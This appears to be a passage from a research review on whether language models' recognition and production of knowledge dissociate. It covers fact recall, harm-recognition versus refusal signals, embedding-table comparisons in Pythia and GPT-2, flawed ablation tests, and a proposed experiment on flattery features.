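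All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly. In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answers, and the models then stated only the new answers but accepted both the old and new answers as true.

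GPT-5.4 and the Gemini 3 models showed a similar gap on real facts. For example, when asked about scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. Correcting for guessing as before gives 2 × 0.84 − 1, or 68%, still well above 50%. More reasoning did not close the gap.

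This one-way dissociation does not require separate mechanisms. A weak memory may be enough to recognise a score but not to recall it, just as the single shared resource in the earlier example could support naming a gesture but not performing it. The results for the invented facts fit this explanation well, because recognition appeared first during learning and lasted longer during forgetting.

The results do not directly contradict West and colleagues either. Stating the score of a basketball game is hard because only one answer is correct, while a conversation can continue in many acceptable ways. It is also unclear whether 2026 models would still misapply the concepts Mancoridis and colleagues used.

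When a test uses different prompts for recognition and production, a difference in the results can reflect the wording of the prompts as well as the model's abilities. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, studied verbs that suggest who caused an event. In "Anna frightened Beth because she...", most readers take "she" to mean Anna. People make different choices when interpreting such pronouns than when producing them, and some models show a similar difference. Larger models were more likely to show it, but it also depended on how the researchers phrased the instructions.

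### Recognising harm and declining to help

Behavioural tests can show that a model gives inconsistent answers, but they reveal little about whether the same internal signal underlies those answers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined two signals in chat models, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether the model will decline it. The signals were not always strongly correlated. In a task designed to tell them apart, changing one had the opposite effect on the model's behaviour from changing the other.

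This counts as a dissociation between recognising and acting because whether a model registers a request as harmful does not fully determine whether it refuses. A model could register that a request is harmful and still help, or refuse a request that it does not register as harmful. Neither could happen if a single signal controlled both recognition and refusal.

The two signals are still connected. Strengthening the harmfulness signal can also make a model refuse, as it would if the judgement normally feeds into the decision. Similarly, noticing that a joke is cruel usually makes a person less likely to laugh, though they may laugh anyway.

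But declining to help is a response to harm, whereas a mirror neuron responds both when an animal performs an action and when it observes the same action. The closest equivalent test would compare recognising a threat with writing one. Still, the finding shows that researchers can separate a judgement from an action inside a model that uses the same network for everything.

Training studies show that it can be difficult to change one ability without changing the other. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model only to distinguish real examples from generated ones also changed what it wrote. The change was measured with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It was 5.89 over four rounds of training, compared with 12.60 when the model was trained only to generate.

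The model's performance also improved, which suggests that learning to recognise good examples can help with other abilities. But any training that changes a network's connections will probably change its writing too, so the divergence alone does not show that recognition and production share anything specific. A useful control would be to train another copy on an unrelated judgement, such as whether a number is prime.

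### Comparing the input and output embeddings

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, looked for a shared code in the connections themselves. The study starts from a double dissociation in people. Some brain injuries destroy the ability to read but spare writing, while others do the reverse. Language models have no obvious division of this kind, but many have separate tables for input and output tokens.

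The input embedding is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers for the first layer. The output embedding is a second table, with another list for each token. The model multiplies this list by the final layer's activations and adds up the results to get the token's score, which determines how likely the token is to come next. Saldaña Ulloa calls the tables a "reading code" and a "writing code", but stresses that this is an analogy and makes no claim about understanding.

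The study compares the tables with four measures:

- whether they agree on the overall pattern of which tokens are close together
- how much mismatch remains after rotating one table to fit the other as well as possible
- how closely each token's two lists point in the same direction after the rotation
- how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both tables

Each measure is rescaled so that two unrelated random tables score 0 and two identical ones score 1:

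rescaled score = (score − random score) / (identical score − random score)

In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, for example, agreement on the overall pattern was 0.210, compared with 0.015 for random tables. The rescaled score is (0.210 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.015), or about 0.20. The scores for direction and neighbours are about 0.39 and 0.45. The index is the average of all four scores. Its published value is 0.308, so the score for the remaining mismatch must be about 0.19.

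Across six Pythia models, the index ranged from 0.23 to 0.35, and model size had no clear effect. The GPT-2 and OPT models scored exactly 1, but only because their design uses the same table for input and output.

The overlap also changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, agreement on the overall pattern rose from 0.015 to 0.494, then fell to 0.210 by the end. The output table moved about 3.2 times as far from its starting point as the input table did. This ratio was similar for common and rare tokens, so frequent tokens did not cause the difference.

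Saldaña Ulloa concludes that the models have a single, entangled code, but an index of about a third could equally describe two partly related codes. Some overlap would also arise because similar words occur in similar contexts. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" tend to have the same words before and after them, so they should be close together in both tables even if the tables do different jobs.

The index is poor evidence about comprehension because the tables are only the first and last steps of the network, and most of the interpretation of a sentence happens in the layers between them. GPT-2's index is 1, three times that of a Pythia model, but this is not good evidence that GPT-2 better understands what it writes.

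### Why the behavioural test failed

Saldaña Ulloa also tried to test whether recognition and production fail together in these models. None of the attempts worked, and the reasons are relevant to other studies.

The first version tested recognition by checking whether a model gave a correct word a higher probability than a particular wrong one. It tested production by checking whether the correct word was the model's most likely next word. Suppose the sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", the target is "are" and the rival is "is":

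| | "are" | "is" | "were" | Recognition | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Pass | Pass |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Fail | Fail |

Model A passes both tests, because the most probable word in the whole vocabulary must also be more probable than the rival. Model B gives "are" a higher probability than "is" but writes "were". No model could write "are" while giving "is" a higher probability. The tests can therefore show a dissociation in only one direction, whatever the model understands.

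Even that dissociation can be misleading. Model B's "were" is perfectly grammatical, so the model failed the production test without making a mistake.

Longer targets are an exception. Suppose the first part of a target has a probability of 0.5 and the first part of its rival has 0.4. A model that always picks the most likely token will start writing the target. If the second parts have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, the whole target has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the whole rival 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The model can then write the target but rank the rival higher. This is a side effect of choosing one token at a time and does not show a failure to comprehend. Suitable pairs were also rare, as only one of 50 purpose-built items had the right lengths for both the GPT-2 and Pythia models.

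The second version involved ablation. Saldaña Ulloa removed one part of a network at a time and compared the damage to recognition with the damage to production, using graded scores instead of passes and fails. Unfortunately, a few ablations did enormous damage. In GPT-2, the largest fall in the production score was more than 100 times the median. An invented example shows why this is a problem:

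| Part removed | Fall in recognition | Fall in production | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 400 | 390 |

Part C seems to matter mainly for production, but removing it did the most damage to both abilities. The large difference between the damage to production and the damage to recognition may only reflect the scale of the production score. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of putting the scores on a common scale, but all three still mostly measured the total damage.

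Ranking the parts by damage avoids this problem. Part C comes first on both lists, so it no longer looks selective. But when a network has several hundred parts, some will rank very differently on the two lists by chance. The largest difference expected by chance was 0.96 on a scale that ends at 1, so even a part that affected only one ability could hardly stand out.

The third problem was that both scores contained the same number. Let a, b and c be the logarithms of the probabilities of the target, the rival and the model's most likely word. The scores were:

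recognition = a − b

production = a − c

Suppose a = −2, b = −3 and c = −1, so that recognition is 1 and production is −1. If an ablation lowers a to −2.5 and leaves b and c unchanged, both scores fall by 0.5. The two abilities seem to fail together, although only the target's probability has changed.

In the real data, changes in the shared term a alone explained 96% of the variation in damage to production and 57% of the variation in damage to recognition. The two kinds of damage had correlations between 0.22 and 0.48. One method of removing the shared term reduced the correlation to 0.13, and another left no detectable correlation. A less likely target does make both tasks harder for the model, so the shared term is not exactly an error. But the correlation follows from how the scores are defined, so finding it reveals nothing new about the network.

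Saldaña Ulloa also tried models with separate layers for reading and writing. Comparing the two sets of layers did not help separate recognition from production, because they differ by design. Shuffling the words in each sentence barely changed the difference between the sets, so the difference cannot have depended much on what the sentences meant.

Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claims based on these tests, which makes the study more useful than a positive result with the same flaws. The study covers only fairly small models that had not been further trained as chatbots.

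### Tests that score the two abilities separately

Saldaña Ulloa concludes that reading and writing cannot be separated at the output of these models. That conclusion is too strong if it covers every possible test. The problems arose from calculating both scores from the same probabilities at the same point in a text. A tester can instead ask a model to write a flattering letter, have people grade it, and later ask the model whether someone else's letter is flattering. The two answers come from different inputs, and passing one test no longer guarantees passing the other.

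The self-disagreement test of Mancoridis and colleagues roughly separates recognition from production, since a model can write a good example and then reject it. Saldaña Ulloa leaves open the possibility of a similar test, in which the model writes several words and the researcher compares them with a reference answer.

The other two problems can still occur in a milder form. Both tasks require the model to follow instructions, so an ablation that damages this ability will lower both scores. Using the same model to write and grade the answers also links the scores, because one misconception can affect both. It is still hard to tell whether a ten-point fall in recognition is larger than a ten-point fall in production.

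A double dissociation does not require the two tests to share a scale, because it compares results only within each test. Suppose removing feature X reduces recognition more than removing feature Y does, while removing Y reduces production more than removing X does. As explained earlier, a single shared resource could not produce this pattern.

### A design for an adequate test

An adequate test of a feature that responds to flattery could work as follows:

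1. Write new letters about invented people and events, so that the model cannot have seen them before. Half should contain flattery and half sincere praise that uses similar words.
2. Test recognition by having the model classify these letters. Test production by having it write flattering letters, and let people who do not know the purpose of the experiment grade them.
3. Match the difficulty of the tasks. If the model writes a good letter 80% of the time, it should classify 90% of letters correctly, because this also corresponds to 80% after correcting for guessing.
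4. Find the feature using a separate set of letters, and measure it before any flattery appears in the model's reply, so that the model is not just re-reading its own words.
5. Remove the feature and repeat both tests.
6. Remove many random directions instead, including some that affect the model's output as much as the feature does. This shows how much damage to expect from any change of that size.
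7. Repeat both tests with apologies in place of flattery. If the scores for apologies fall as well, the feature probably has a more general role.

With 400 letters in each test, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about two percentage points for production and three for recognition. Large effects would therefore be easy to detect, but detecting small ones would require more letters.

Suppose the model scores 80% on both tests before any change and about 78% after the removal of a random direction. These are the four possible patterns after removing the feature, with invented scores corrected for guessing:

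| | Production falls | Production stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognition falls** | Recognition 45%, production 42%: the feature helps with both | Recognition 45%, production 79%: the feature helps the model recognise flattery but is not needed to write it |
| **Recognition stays** | Recognition 79%, production 42%: the feature helps the model write flattery but is not needed to recognise it | Recognition 79%, production 78%: neither ability needs the feature |

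The top-left pattern would be the best evidence that a dual response contributes to comprehension, provided that the model could still recognise and write apologies. In the bottom-left pattern, the feature's activity during reading might only reflect the model's prediction of what comes next. If one feature showed either of the mixed patterns and a second feature showed the opposite one, the two results together would form a double dissociation.

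If both scores stay the same, the feature may be a by-product, or another part of the network may have compensated for its loss. Steering can help distinguish these possibilities because it can show whether the feature influences production, even when the model can work without it.

Steering is harder to interpret in the recognition test. Suppose the unsteered model labels 90% of flattering letters and 10% of sincere ones as flattery, so it is right 90% of the time. After steering, it labels 99% of the flattering letters and 55% of the sincere ones as flattery. It detects more flattery, but its accuracy falls to (99 + 45) / 2, or 72%. Steering has made the model more likely to label any letter as flattery without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. Researchers should therefore report the results for both kinds of letter, as Davidson and colleagues did for true and false statements.

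Classifying letters tests only the most basic level of comprehension. Researchers could repeat the same ablations with questions about what the writer wants, and what he would do if he learned that the reader had no influence over his promotion. A model might lose the ability to answer these questions but still spot flattering words.
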